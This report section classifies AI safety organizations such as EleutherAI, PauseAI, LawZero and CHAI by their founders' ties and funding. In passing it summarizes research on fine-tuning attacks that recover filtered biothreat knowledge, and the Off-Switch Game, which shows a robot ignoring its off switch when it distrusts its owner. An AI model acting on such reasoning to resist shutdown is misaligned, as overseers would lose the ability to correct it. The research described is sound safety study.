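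No single definition suits every purpose, so it is sensible to give both a wide and a narrow count and label each. The wide count should include all three institutes, which were founded outside effective altruist and rationalist networks and, on the funding known so far, are funded from outside them too. The narrow count should depend on an organization's work, not its vocabulary. The Ada Lovelace Institute has a fair claim to inclusion because of its research on evaluating foundation models, although that is only part of what it does. AI Now is a borderline case, and its claim will be stronger if it uses MacArthur's $2 million to build a lasting programme on military AI. DAIR should be left out, as Gebru would probably prefer.

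## Groups started by volunteers: EleutherAI, Encode and PauseAI

Unlike DAIR, EleutherAI clearly works on AI safety, even in the narrow sense. Its researchers study how language models reach their results and how to keep dangerous knowledge out of them. But it is less clearly independent of EA and rationalist networks than DAIR is. It began as a hobby project with no EA money, but its founders worried about AI alignment and soon wrote for the rationalists' forums, and Open Philanthropy later became an important funder. Encode, PauseAI and the Human Line Project also began with volunteers, who came to AI by very different routes.

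### A chat server and a copy of GPT-3

In mid-2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, but let only selected people use it and kept the model private. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao wanted a version that anyone could download and study. The idea came up on another hobbyist's server on Discord, a chat platform, and in July they opened a server of their own. They first called it LibreAI, then EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty.

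Leahy had access to many of Google's AI chips through a programme that lends them to researchers. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that nobody expected to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and "we didn't exactly have anything better to do". According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by five members about how the group worked, most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. The group had no formal membership, and anyone could join the server, read the discussions and offer to help.

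OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers had to assemble their own. They published the result, an 800-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile, on New Year's Day 2021. The next day they announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, which would supply the graphics processors (GPUs) needed to train a very large model. The deal involved no money. In return for the GPUs, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, make a smaller version of the model that was easier to run, and publish the model for anyone to use.

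The first two models, GPT-Neo, had 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The volunteers considered them practice runs and left them in storage for months before releasing them in March 2021. They were surprised when people rushed to use them. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed that June, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Phang and colleagues describe each release as the largest public English-language model of its type at the time, though they exclude an 11-billion-parameter rival because it performed poorly. The volunteers never built a model as large as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, partly because of a global shortage of GPUs.

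### From hobby to institute

Phang and colleagues acknowledged that volunteers joined projects with enthusiasm, then drifted away or delivered their work late. By early 2023, many core members had taken jobs elsewhere or started companies. EleutherAI concluded that few people could keep doing advanced research alongside a forty-hour-a-week job. It incorporated as a nonprofit research institute, and more than twenty regular contributors began working on research full time.

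Stella Biderman, who had helped lead the volunteers' research, became executive director of the new institute. Two of the three founders, Leahy and Black, had left to start Conjecture, an alignment company, though Leahy joined the institute's board. The third, Gao, went to work at OpenAI.

The July 2020 server is a better starting point for EleutherAI than the 2023 incorporation, because the institute inherited the server's name, projects and people. Dating the founding to 2023 would mean checking Biderman and her two fellow managers for effective altruist or rationalist ties, instead of the server's founders.

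The institute also changed what EleutherAI worked on. Other groups were now releasing large models, so EleutherAI's researchers could study the questions they had wanted the models for. Pythia, a family of models from 2023, came with copies saved at many points during training and a record of the order of each model's training data, so researchers can trace when an ability appears. The Evaluation Harness, a program that runs the same tests on different models, became a standard tool. It addressed the problem that different papers sometimes report different scores for the same model on the same test, which Biderman described in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, her statement to a US Senate forum.

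EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, fewer than in 2023, plus about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It reports more than 200 papers and 100 million downloads of its models. Its safety researchers study deception, sycophancy and models' awareness of being tested. They also develop safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

People who worry about AI disagree about open release. EleutherAI argues that outsiders can't check a model they can't examine, and that companies have a commercial reason to play down risks. Biderman told the senators that the safety filters on popular commercial models were better at making them look safe than at making them safe. Opponents of open release argue that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that publishing better models and training tools may speed up the development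 of dangerous ones. Phang and colleagues accepted part of this objection, conceding that a group that holds its discussions in public can't vet every dangerous idea before strangers read it.

### An experiment in keeping a model ignorant

EleutherAI's best-known safety study is about making open release less risky. Developers usually add safeguards after training, for example by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. The dangerous knowledge remains in the model, and a few hundred steps of further training, called fine-tuning, can make it accessible again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would resist such tampering if it had not been trained on text about the dangerous subject.

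They chose biology related to biological weapons, using fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the hazardous kind. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject, and a simple program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. In the stronger version of the filter, the researchers discarded everything flagged, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, so only about 5% of that stage's documents were removed. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

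The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in their training data, so the filter probably caused any difference in their behavior.

The standard test of the models' knowledge, WMDP-Bio, has four possible answers to each question. Guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 questions. They also made a 1,076-question version that hid the list of options and measured the probability the model gave each answer separately.

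They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

| Test or attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Clear improvement | Slightly better than filtering |
| Questions with the options hidden | Close to chance | Slightly worse than filtering |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | No recovery of knowledge | Fails quickly |
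| Fine-tuning on biothreat papers | Resists for 10,000 steps | Fails quickly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tuning with the answer supplied | Fails | Fails |

The fourth row shows the main result. After fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models still showed less knowledge of the subject than the ordinary model, and they withstood over ten times as much tampering as models with earlier safeguards. They were not immune, however, and EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account for general readers, notes that every model's score rose under this attack. It also reports a slight loss of general knowledge with the stronger filter, whereas the paper's abstract reports no loss of unrelated abilities.

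Ten thousand steps is also less protection than it sounds, because the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting the data is harder, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. That cost would deter an amateur more than a government or a well-funded group. A model that can search the web can also look up what it never learned, though a person with the same search tool could do so without the model.

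Filtering probably works better against some dangers than others. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise without them. They also tried training models on false biology, but this worked no better than filtering and often increased the models' scores. Their models were small and weaker than others of the same size, so the study doesn't show how well filtering works on the most capable systems. The AI company Thinking Machines cites the study in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, a call for proposals that requests better ways to find hazardous data without discarding useful science.

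Biderman had the original idea for the study. Three of its ten authors worked at EleutherAI and the other seven at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. CoreWeave donated GPUs for developing the filters, and the tampering experiments ran on a British research supercomputer. A Cambridge fellowship in AI safety paid part of Kyle O'Brien's costs.

### Who paid for EleutherAI

EleutherAI's initial support came from outside EA and, for the first two years, was mostly computing power lent by Google and CoreWeave and time given by members. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund rejected an application from Leahy because they thought the group was mostly making AI more capable, though they were willing to consider alignment research by some of the same people. The rejection is good evidence that EleutherAI did not begin as an EA project, but the application shows that its founders were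 prepared to take EA money.

The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the nonprofit's first backers as Stability AI, which makes image generators; Hugging Face, which hosts AI models; the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda; the design company Canva; and the investor Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. These backers had their own interests in open models. CoreWeave, for example, rents out GPUs, and more public models bring it more customers. Such interests are a reason to ask about commercial influence, but they don't link the money to effective altruism.

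In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose, then EleutherAI's head of interpretability, to do research and hire others to help her. Spread evenly, that is about $660,000 a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put EleutherAI's annual budget at under $3 million in early 2025, so the grant would cover at least 22% of it. Holdings' profile of the charity, *Eleutherai Institute*, gives its revenue as $2.8 million, and the grant would equal about 24% of that.

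Both figures are just over the one-fifth threshold for calling an organization EA-funded, and a different way of counting could put them below it. The budget may not include donated GPUs. If they were worth more than about $300,000 a year on top of a $3 million budget, the grant's share would fall below a fifth. The payments may also vary from year to year.

Losing the grant would hurt EleutherAI in any case. According to Lucido's summary of the institute's 2024 tax filing, five salaries between $104,000 and $165,000 added up to $617,000, slightly less than the grant's yearly average. EleutherAI's other backers in early 2025 included Omidyar Network, Hugging Face and Stability AI, but it would probably need more than one of them to replace that much money.

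According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, a prominent venture capitalist offered to raise a far larger sum, $100 million, for EleutherAI if it gave up its nonprofit status, and Biderman declined. Foundations were still wary of her because OpenAI had also started as a nonprofit, and they would ask how they could know that EleutherAI wouldn't "pull an OpenAI". Her refusal shows independence from investors at considerable cost, since former employees have tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to AI companies. It is little evidence of independence from EA donors, who had not asked her to give up anything comparable.

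EleutherAI also runs a programme on the safety of open-weight models with FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among FAR.AI's principal supporters. If FAR.AI pays for the joint programme, some of EleutherAI's work depends on EA-linked money that a search for grants to EleutherAI would miss. The partnership doesn't show whether EleutherAI had EA ties in 2020, because FAR.AI did not exist then.

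### What the founders believed

The founders' interest in alignment is the best reason to doubt that EleutherAI was an outsider to effective altruist and rationalist networks. The group's 2021 retrospective calls alignment one of the most important problems of our lifetime, if not the most important, and describes safety research as a primary motivation from the start. One visitor remarked that members would discuss a good test result and then banter just as happily about AI taking the Earth apart.

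Leahy's interest predated the group. In 2019 he built a copy of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after discussing the risks with people who worked on AI safety. Some of his ideas came from such conversations, but conversations don't count as a tie, which requires a role or a commitment.

The clearest links to the rationalists date from after July 2020. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist well known on LessWrong, joined the server while the volunteers were building their first models. During the first year, members published what the retrospective calls their first contribution to the wider alignment community, a post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research. By 2022 EleutherAI had adapted the curriculum of a Cambridge course on AI safety for a reading group. When Leahy stepped down, he invited people to follow Conjecture's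 posts on LessWrong.

EleutherAI also influenced its own members. Shivanshu Purohit, later one of the institute's three managers, wrote in the retrospective that the group had led him to focus on AI safety "for the first time in my life." He reached the field through an interest in building language models, without an EA student group or careers adviser.

Accounts of the EleutherAI founders' motives vary with the audience. In 2021, members writing for their own community stressed alignment and the fun of the project. Two years later, Biderman told senators that the founders had objected to the secrecy around GPT-3 because it held back innovation and research on the model's capabilities, limitations and biases. These motives are compatible, and people can share the rationalists' fears without belonging to the rationalist community.

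Like AI Safety Asia, EleutherAI is "not determinable" on the strict test. Its own histories don't describe what Black and Gao did before 2020, and members often used pseudonyms, so an earlier tie could be easy to miss. If EleutherAI has to be put in a category, it should be counted as outside-founded but EA-funded, because its known ties came after the founding. It would count as EA-linked if any of the three founders posted regularly on LessWrong before July 2020.

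### Encode

Sneha Revanur was 15 when she started Encode Justice, now called Encode, in 2020. California was about to vote on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with assessments of the risk of releasing each defendant. Revanur, a high-school student in San Jose, feared that the algorithms used for these assessments would discriminate by race and organized other students against the measure. Voters rejected it that November.

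A 15-year-old has no career to examine, so the campaign is better evidence of her background. Bail algorithms were a central subject in AI ethics at the time but a marginal one in effective altruism. A student recruited through EA would have been more likely to start with pandemics or advanced AI.

Encode later moved towards the concerns of the better-known safety groups. In 2023 it published a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute calling for action on both present harms and future threats. The following year it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with substantial Open Philanthropy funding. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Gebru would probably see this shift as an example of EA setting the agenda for others, though many people with no connection to EA also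 became more worried about advanced AI after ChatGPT's release.

Encode began as a volunteer group and grew to around a thousand young members in some 30 countries, with a small paid staff. Its funders have included Omidyar Network. Encode was founded outside effective altruist (EA) and rationalist networks, but whether it is also EA-funded depends on how much of its income comes from EA donors, which public tax returns don't show because they omit donors' names.

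### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023. The group wants governments to agree on an international halt to training more powerful AI systems until developers can show the systems are safe. It held its first protest that May, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. PauseAI depends mainly on volunteers in local and national groups, so counting only its paid staff understates its size.

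Meindertsma's background is in software companies, which makes him a plausible outsider, but effective altruists and rationalists already knew the cause he took up. The Future of Life Institute had published its open letter calling for a six-month pause only weeks earlier. An early donor, Greg Colbourn, had founded a hotel in Blackpool where effective altruists could live cheaply while working on their projects. His support counts as EA-linked money under the test for donors, and one such donor can easily supply a fifth of a small group's budget. PauseAI is probably outside-founded but EA-funded, though confirming that it was outside-founded would require a dated record of Meindertsma's activities before 2023.

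PauseAI US is a separate organization from PauseAI and is classified differently. Its founder, Holly Elmore, had organized effective altruists at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities. She has since sharply criticized the movement for its closeness to AI companies, but she had those ties when she started the group, so it is EA-linked.

### The Human Line Project

The Human Line Project has the least connection to EA of these groups. Étienne Brisson, a business coach from Quebec, started it in 2025 after a relative developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT and had to go to hospital. Nothing in Brisson's earlier career suggests a tie to the EA or rationalist communities. The project collects accounts of similar cases and brings together the people affected and their families.

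Whether it belongs in the field depends on how the field is defined. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for the training programme MATS, includes the project among the organizations found. The contractor had thought of AI safety mainly as preventing human extinction or the loss of freedom, and was surprised to find the project there. The contractor was also somewhat dismissive of its likely impact, then embarrassed by that reaction.

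The project clearly meets the wide definition, since its subject is harm that AI systems may already be causing. It doesn't meet the narrow one, although its cases may interest researchers whose work does. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions is an extreme example of sycophancy, one of the failures EleutherAI studies. The project was founded outside effective altruist and rationalist networks, but its funding is impossible to classify because it is small and there is no public breakdown of its donations.

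## Organizations started by university researchers

The volunteers who started EleutherAI and PauseAI had to find their own money and equipment and build a reputation. Professors already have much of this. Their university pays them a salary while a project starts, graduate students can do the early research, and government research councils consider proposals from anyone with a strong enough record. A famous scientist can also get a meeting with a minister or a foundation president without an introduction. Academics therefore don't need a movement to recruit or vouch for them, which makes them likely founders of organizations outside EA and rationalist networks.

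Public research money mostly pays for defined projects lasting a few years, and rarely covers large numbers of GPUs or salaries that compete with AI companies'. A professor who wants these has to ask a company, a government minister or a philanthropist, and EA-linked donors supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025. He has taught at the University of Montreal since 1993 and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. For most of his career he tried to make AI more capable. In LawZero's launch statement, he dates his "new scientific direction" to 2023, when he recognized how quickly private laboratories were approaching artificial general intelligence.

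Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder, had already given Mila $2.4 million in 2017 for safety research by Bengio and his colleagues. Bengio therefore knew the field's main funder years before he changed direction, though the grant doesn't make him an effective altruist.

LawZero opened in June 2025 with more than 15 researchers and $30 million in donations, according to Fortune (2025). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the sum at $40 million, which is probably the same amount in Canadian dollars. The launch statement lists five donors but not the amount each gave: the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Decoder described many of these donors as part of the effective altruism movement.

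Three of the five donors meet the test for being EA-linked. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn clearly do. FLI keeps some distance from EA, but Tallinn co-founded it and sits on its board. Schmidt Sciences is funded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages accounts from which individuals recommend gifts, so the original donor could be almost anyone. The three EA-linked donors would fall below the one-fifth threshold only if they gave less than $6 million between them, which seems unlikely given their size.

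LawZero's main project is Scientist AI. AI companies mostly build agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. Bengio wants a system with no goals, which proposes explanations for what it observes, estimates how likely each one is, and uses them to answer questions. It could then act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's action would cause harm before the agent took it. The surrounding software would block the action if that probability was too high. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The guardrail would have to understand the actions of agents that may be very capable, and companies would have to agree to install it. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year.

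The Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant in August 2025. LawZero didn't disclose the amount, but The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero had by then raised just over US$35 million in total, so the grant was probably a few million dollars. In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer". On September 16, Canada and Germany announced C$300 million in funding for LawZero, which will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

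BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) says LawZero "secured" the money, but LawZero (2026) calls it a commitment of "up to" C$300 million, which is somewhat more than US$200 million. If all of it arrives, LawZero's first US$35 million, only part of which came from EA-linked donors, will make up about a seventh of the total.

LawZero is therefore outside-founded but EA-funded, based on its launch donations, although the government now pays for most of its work. Solomon welcomed the government's investment as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms". According to the launch statement, nonprofit status would insulate LawZero from market and government pressures, but a government that pays for most of an institute's work can put a good deal of pressure on it.

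### Stuart Russell's center and association

Stuart Russell, who has taught computer science at Berkeley since 1986, began worrying about advanced AI before the effective altruist or rationalist communities existed. He wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Its first edition, published in 1995, five years before Yudkowsky founded MIRI, includes a section called "What if we do succeed?"

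Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016 with colleagues from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. CHAI had EA funding from the start. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million over five years, then about $11.4 million more in 2021. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and FLI also made grants.

Russell's ties are a borderline case. By the time CHAI opened, he was on FLI's scientific advisory board and MIRI listed him as a research adviser. Both are roles within the network, but eminent scientists lend their names to many organizations, and an unpaid advisory seat is a much weaker tie than a job or a pledge. His concern about AI clearly didn't come from MIRI. It is more reasonable to treat him as an outsider who became friendly with the network than as a member of it. A stricter reviewer would count the MIRI listing and classify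 both of Russell's organizations as EA-linked.

CHAI's best-known idea is that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. Russell and three colleagues showed why in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot is considering an action equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 (half of 10 minus half of 6), and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits and lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the expected value is 5. The robot therefore has a reason to let its owner switch it off, which it would not have if it were already certain of the action's value.

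The argument depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*p*, which is better than acting at once only if *p* is below 37.5%. A robot that thinks its owner is incompetent would therefore ignore the off switch. Other researchers have objected that a machine could learn enough about its owner to lose the uncertainty that made it defer.

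CHAI often appears on lists of AI safety nonprofits, but it is part of the University of California. It has no tax return or legal board of its own, and its donors give to the university. A strict count of nonprofits should exclude it, or at least label it as part of a university. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists CHAI among nine organizations that staff at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's donors, consult about disputed grants, though the panel can't approve or veto anything.

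The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Russell and others launched in 2024, is a separate nonprofit. Russell became its president, and Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, ran it on an interim basis. It is a membership body that mainly organizes conferences. The first took place in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI, and the second took place there a year later. The founders chose the name because they wanted researchers on catastrophic risk and researchers on present harms in the same association, though most of their institutions had developed separately. The Economic Times' *AI safety hangs in balance as India rushes in* counts the association among a new group of nonprofits that work with governments and industry on safeguards.

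FLI gave IASEAI $1.95 million in 2025, the second largest of its eight grants that year and more than a quarter of the $7.08 million total. The grant was less than a fifth of IASEAI's income only if that income was more than $9.75 million. That is very unlikely for an organization with three full-time equivalents in the 2025 tally of AI safety staff, even with two large conferences to pay for. Like CHAI, IASEAI is best classified as outside-founded but EA-funded, with the same doubt about Russell's advisory roles.

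### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

The Stanford Center for AI Safety, which opened in 2018, has its roots in aviation and software engineering. Its leaders include Mykel Kochenderfer, who helped design a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision before he came to Stanford, and Clark Barrett, who writes programs that prove mathematically whether software can go wrong. In 2017 they and three colleagues published Reluplex, a method for proving facts about a neural network, and tried it on a drone version of the collision-warning system. A proof covers every situation in a given range, while testing covers only the situations tried. For example, a proof can establish that the network will never advise a left turn when an aircraft is approaching from the left.

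Companies pay the center a yearly membership fee for access to its research and students. Companies seldom publish such fees, so the center's first-year income can't be compared directly with CHAI's. Its professors also hold ordinary research grants. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford about $150,000 in 2022 for alignment research by Barrett and a student, but that would pay for only a small part of a center listed in the 2025 tally with 20 full-time equivalents.

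The Stanford center's founders and funding probably both come from outside effective altruist (EA) and rationalist networks, which is true of no other organization in this group. Like CHAI, it is part of a university rather than a separate nonprofit. It is easy to confuse with the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, whose Open Philanthropy grants could make the Stanford center look far more dependent on EA than it is.

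### A mathematician and three computer scientists

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal, the best-known mathematics prize, in July 2026. He took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and that September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers. The first semester begins in January 2027. MAISI is not part of a university, but it will run seminars and working groups much like a mathematics department. It will sometimes skip peer review to publish faster.

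Tsimerman told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems without known answers (*Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*). He had followed AI with growing concern for about a decade.

All of MAISI's known funding, an initial $10 million, comes from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the funder approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Few research councils could approve a grant that quickly, which helps explain why an academic in a hurry would go to an EA-linked donor first.

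It is less clear whether MAISI's founders came from outside these networks. In 2025 Tsimerman wrote a paper with Andrew Critch on the ways AI could kill all or nearly all of humanity. Critch previously worked at MIRI, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches the rationalists' methods, and sits on the board of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. Writing one paper with a prominent rationalist doesn't make Tsimerman a member of the community, but he is only one of MAISI's co-founders, and the others' backgrounds also need to be checked. MAISI's classification is "not determinable" for now, but would be "outside-founded but EA-funded" if Tsimerman's background is typical of the team.

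The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar aim. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs; Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to help start it. The institute takes cryptography as its model. Early codes were secure only until somebody broke them. Modern cryptographers first define "secure", then build a system and prove that it meets the definition under stated assumptions. The founders want to do the same for superintelligence, which will be hard because "safe" covers many more situations than "secret". Their careers are further evidence that established academics are coming to AI safety through their own fields.

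### Do academics end up with EA-linked money?

| Organization | First known large funding | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI (2016) | $5.6 million, Open Philanthropy | Outside-founded but EA-funded |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety (2018) | Company memberships, amounts unpublished | Outside-founded and outside-funded |
| IASEAI (2024) | $1.95 million, FLI | Outside-founded but EA-funded |
| LawZero (2025) | $30 million, five named donors, three EA-linked | Outside-founded but EA-funded |
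| MAISI (2026) | $10 million, Coefficient Giving | Not determinable, EA-funded |

Four of the five organizations took EA-linked money early, which fits the idea that academics found organizations independently and then come to rely on EA-linked donors. But five cases are very few, and Russell started two of them. The sequence is also slightly misleading for CHAI and MAISI, which had the money when they opened and might not have opened without it.

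An academic could fairly argue that almost any serious group will have received money from Coefficient Giving because it is such a large funder. Manifund's bulletin attributes about $566 million of AI safety giving in 2025 to the funders it profiles, with a little double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million, or 72%. A professor who applied to every suitable foundation and accepted every offer would probably get some of its money, just as a medical researcher in Britain probably gets some of the Wellcome Trust's.

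Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, built his career independently of effective altruists. But Goldberg (2026) reports that Good Ventures, the Tuna and Moskovitz foundation, funds his public advocacy for AI safety at the University of Toronto. Hinton complained that philanthropists fund most safety work, while companies put 99% of their investment into making models smarter. The university institute that houses his advocacy work opened in 2019 with a gift from another family foundation.

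This reply is a good answer to anyone who treats a grant as evidence of who founded a group, but it doesn't show that the groups are financially independent. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, MAISI would lose all its known funding, and it wouldn't help MAISI that other institutes had the same problem.

The reply may also weaken over time. Coefficient Giving now considers helping to create organizations it thinks should exist part of its job. Its Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A professor with no earlier tie to EA who starts an institute in response to such an offer would still count as an outside founder, even though the funder chose the problem. Gebru's complaint about EA's influence on research would apply more strongly to such an institute than to CHAI, whose founder had been writing about the problem for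 20 years.

### Academics whom governments and Schmidt Sciences pay

Many academics do safety research mainly with funding from outside effective altruist and rationalist networks. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, robustness and the control of AI systems. Its current round offers about $1.5 million per project for one year.

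Canada pays for similar work through its national AI safety institute. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that two of its fellows, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, are among four Canadian researchers with new grants for alignment. CIFAR (2026), the research organization that manages the programme, says Jiang studies failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model fails once per 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 99% chance of finding nothing, yet a model with millions of users would fail many times a day. Jiang plans to adapt methods that statisticians use for rare events.

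Even this money has some connection to EA. The Canadian grants are part of the Alignment Project, an international programme led by the UK AI Security Institute, with Bengio and Goldwasser on its advisory board. Its pooled fund of more than £27 million includes money from AI companies, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the EA-linked fund that also paid for AI Safety Asia's events. The Canadian researchers' grants still count as publicly funded because they come through a government programme.

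Schmidt Sciences, which gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, prefers to fund academics. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists a $500,000 award to three of the university's professors for AI safety research and $92,364 to a fourth for work on language model safety. The Schmidts supply the foundation's money, and advice from two people with strong EA ties isn't enough to make it EA-linked. Those advisers to the Schmidt programme are JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for years at Open Philanthropy.

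LawZero is the only nonprofit founded by these academics with government or Schmidt money, and most of the others have little reason to start one. A professor can use a public grant to hire two students and start work in an existing laboratory, but quickly assembling a team of 30 requires a new organization and a donor who can decide quickly. Lists of nonprofits therefore overrepresent academics who needed philanthropy. The 2025 tally includes more than a dozen professors' research groups alongside the independent organizations, and a search of charity registers would miss nearly all of these groups.

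## National organizations in Europe

AI safety groups that want to influence a government often present themselves as national organizations. CeSIA, for example, is the French Center for AI Safety, and KIRA's name is a German abbreviation. Such names show where a group works and whom it hopes to persuade, but its founders may have recently run the local effective altruism (EA) group. Of the six European organizations described here, two are linked to EA, one was founded outside EA and rationalist networks, and three can't yet be classified.

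### The Future Society

The Future Society started in 2014 at the Harvard Kennedy School. Nicolas Miailhe, its co-founder and longtime president, was a French specialist in technology policy who had worked for years in India. He came to AI by asking how governments could cope with fast technological change, an ordinary subject at a school of government, and has no known tie to EA or the rationalists from before 2014. Harvard already had an EA student group, but sharing a campus with it does not count as a tie. This check does not fully cover the others at the school who helped Miailhe, but it would be surprising if any of them had come to the project through EA, which had barely taken up AI in 2014.

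The group's early projects had little in common with MIRI's. In 2017 and 2018 it ran an online debate in several languages about how to govern AI, and it later helped Rwanda write a national AI policy. Its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, began in 2019 with a focus on AI and the rule of law.

The Future Society is an American charity, but it now works largely on European policy, especially the European Union's AI Act. Its paper *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed that developers of general-purpose models should have more duties as their models become more capable. The Act, which became law in 2024, has two tiers. Nearly all developers of such models must document them, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test for severe dangers and reduce them. This similarity is only weak evidence that the paper influenced the Act, because several governments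 were also proposing tiers in autumn 2023.

At first the organization relied on support from the Kennedy School and on projects for governments and international bodies. It has since received grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both EA-linked under the test for donors. It therefore counts as founded outside EA and rationalist networks but probably EA-funded, though government contracts could keep the EA-linked share of its funding below a fifth. It has 18 full-time equivalent staff in the 2025 tally of AI safety staff.

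### The Existential Risk Observatory and KIRA

Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands in 2021 to make the public and politicians more aware of threats to human survival, above all AI. His background in sustainable energy engineering and climate campaigning seems to lie outside effective altruist and rationalist networks. The organization is still a borderline case for this report because of his early activity on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, where he published a post in November 2020 asking whether to postpone artificial general intelligence until it could be made safe. One post doesn't establish a tie to the rationalist network, and people worried about extinction from AI had few other places to discuss it in 2020, so the post may show only that he was interested in the subject.

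The Observatory is classed as "not determinable" for that reason. Like PauseAI, it is small enough that one EA-linked grant could make it EA-funded. Barten does much of its work himself. He has written several articles for *TIME*, including one with Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI in the Netherlands.

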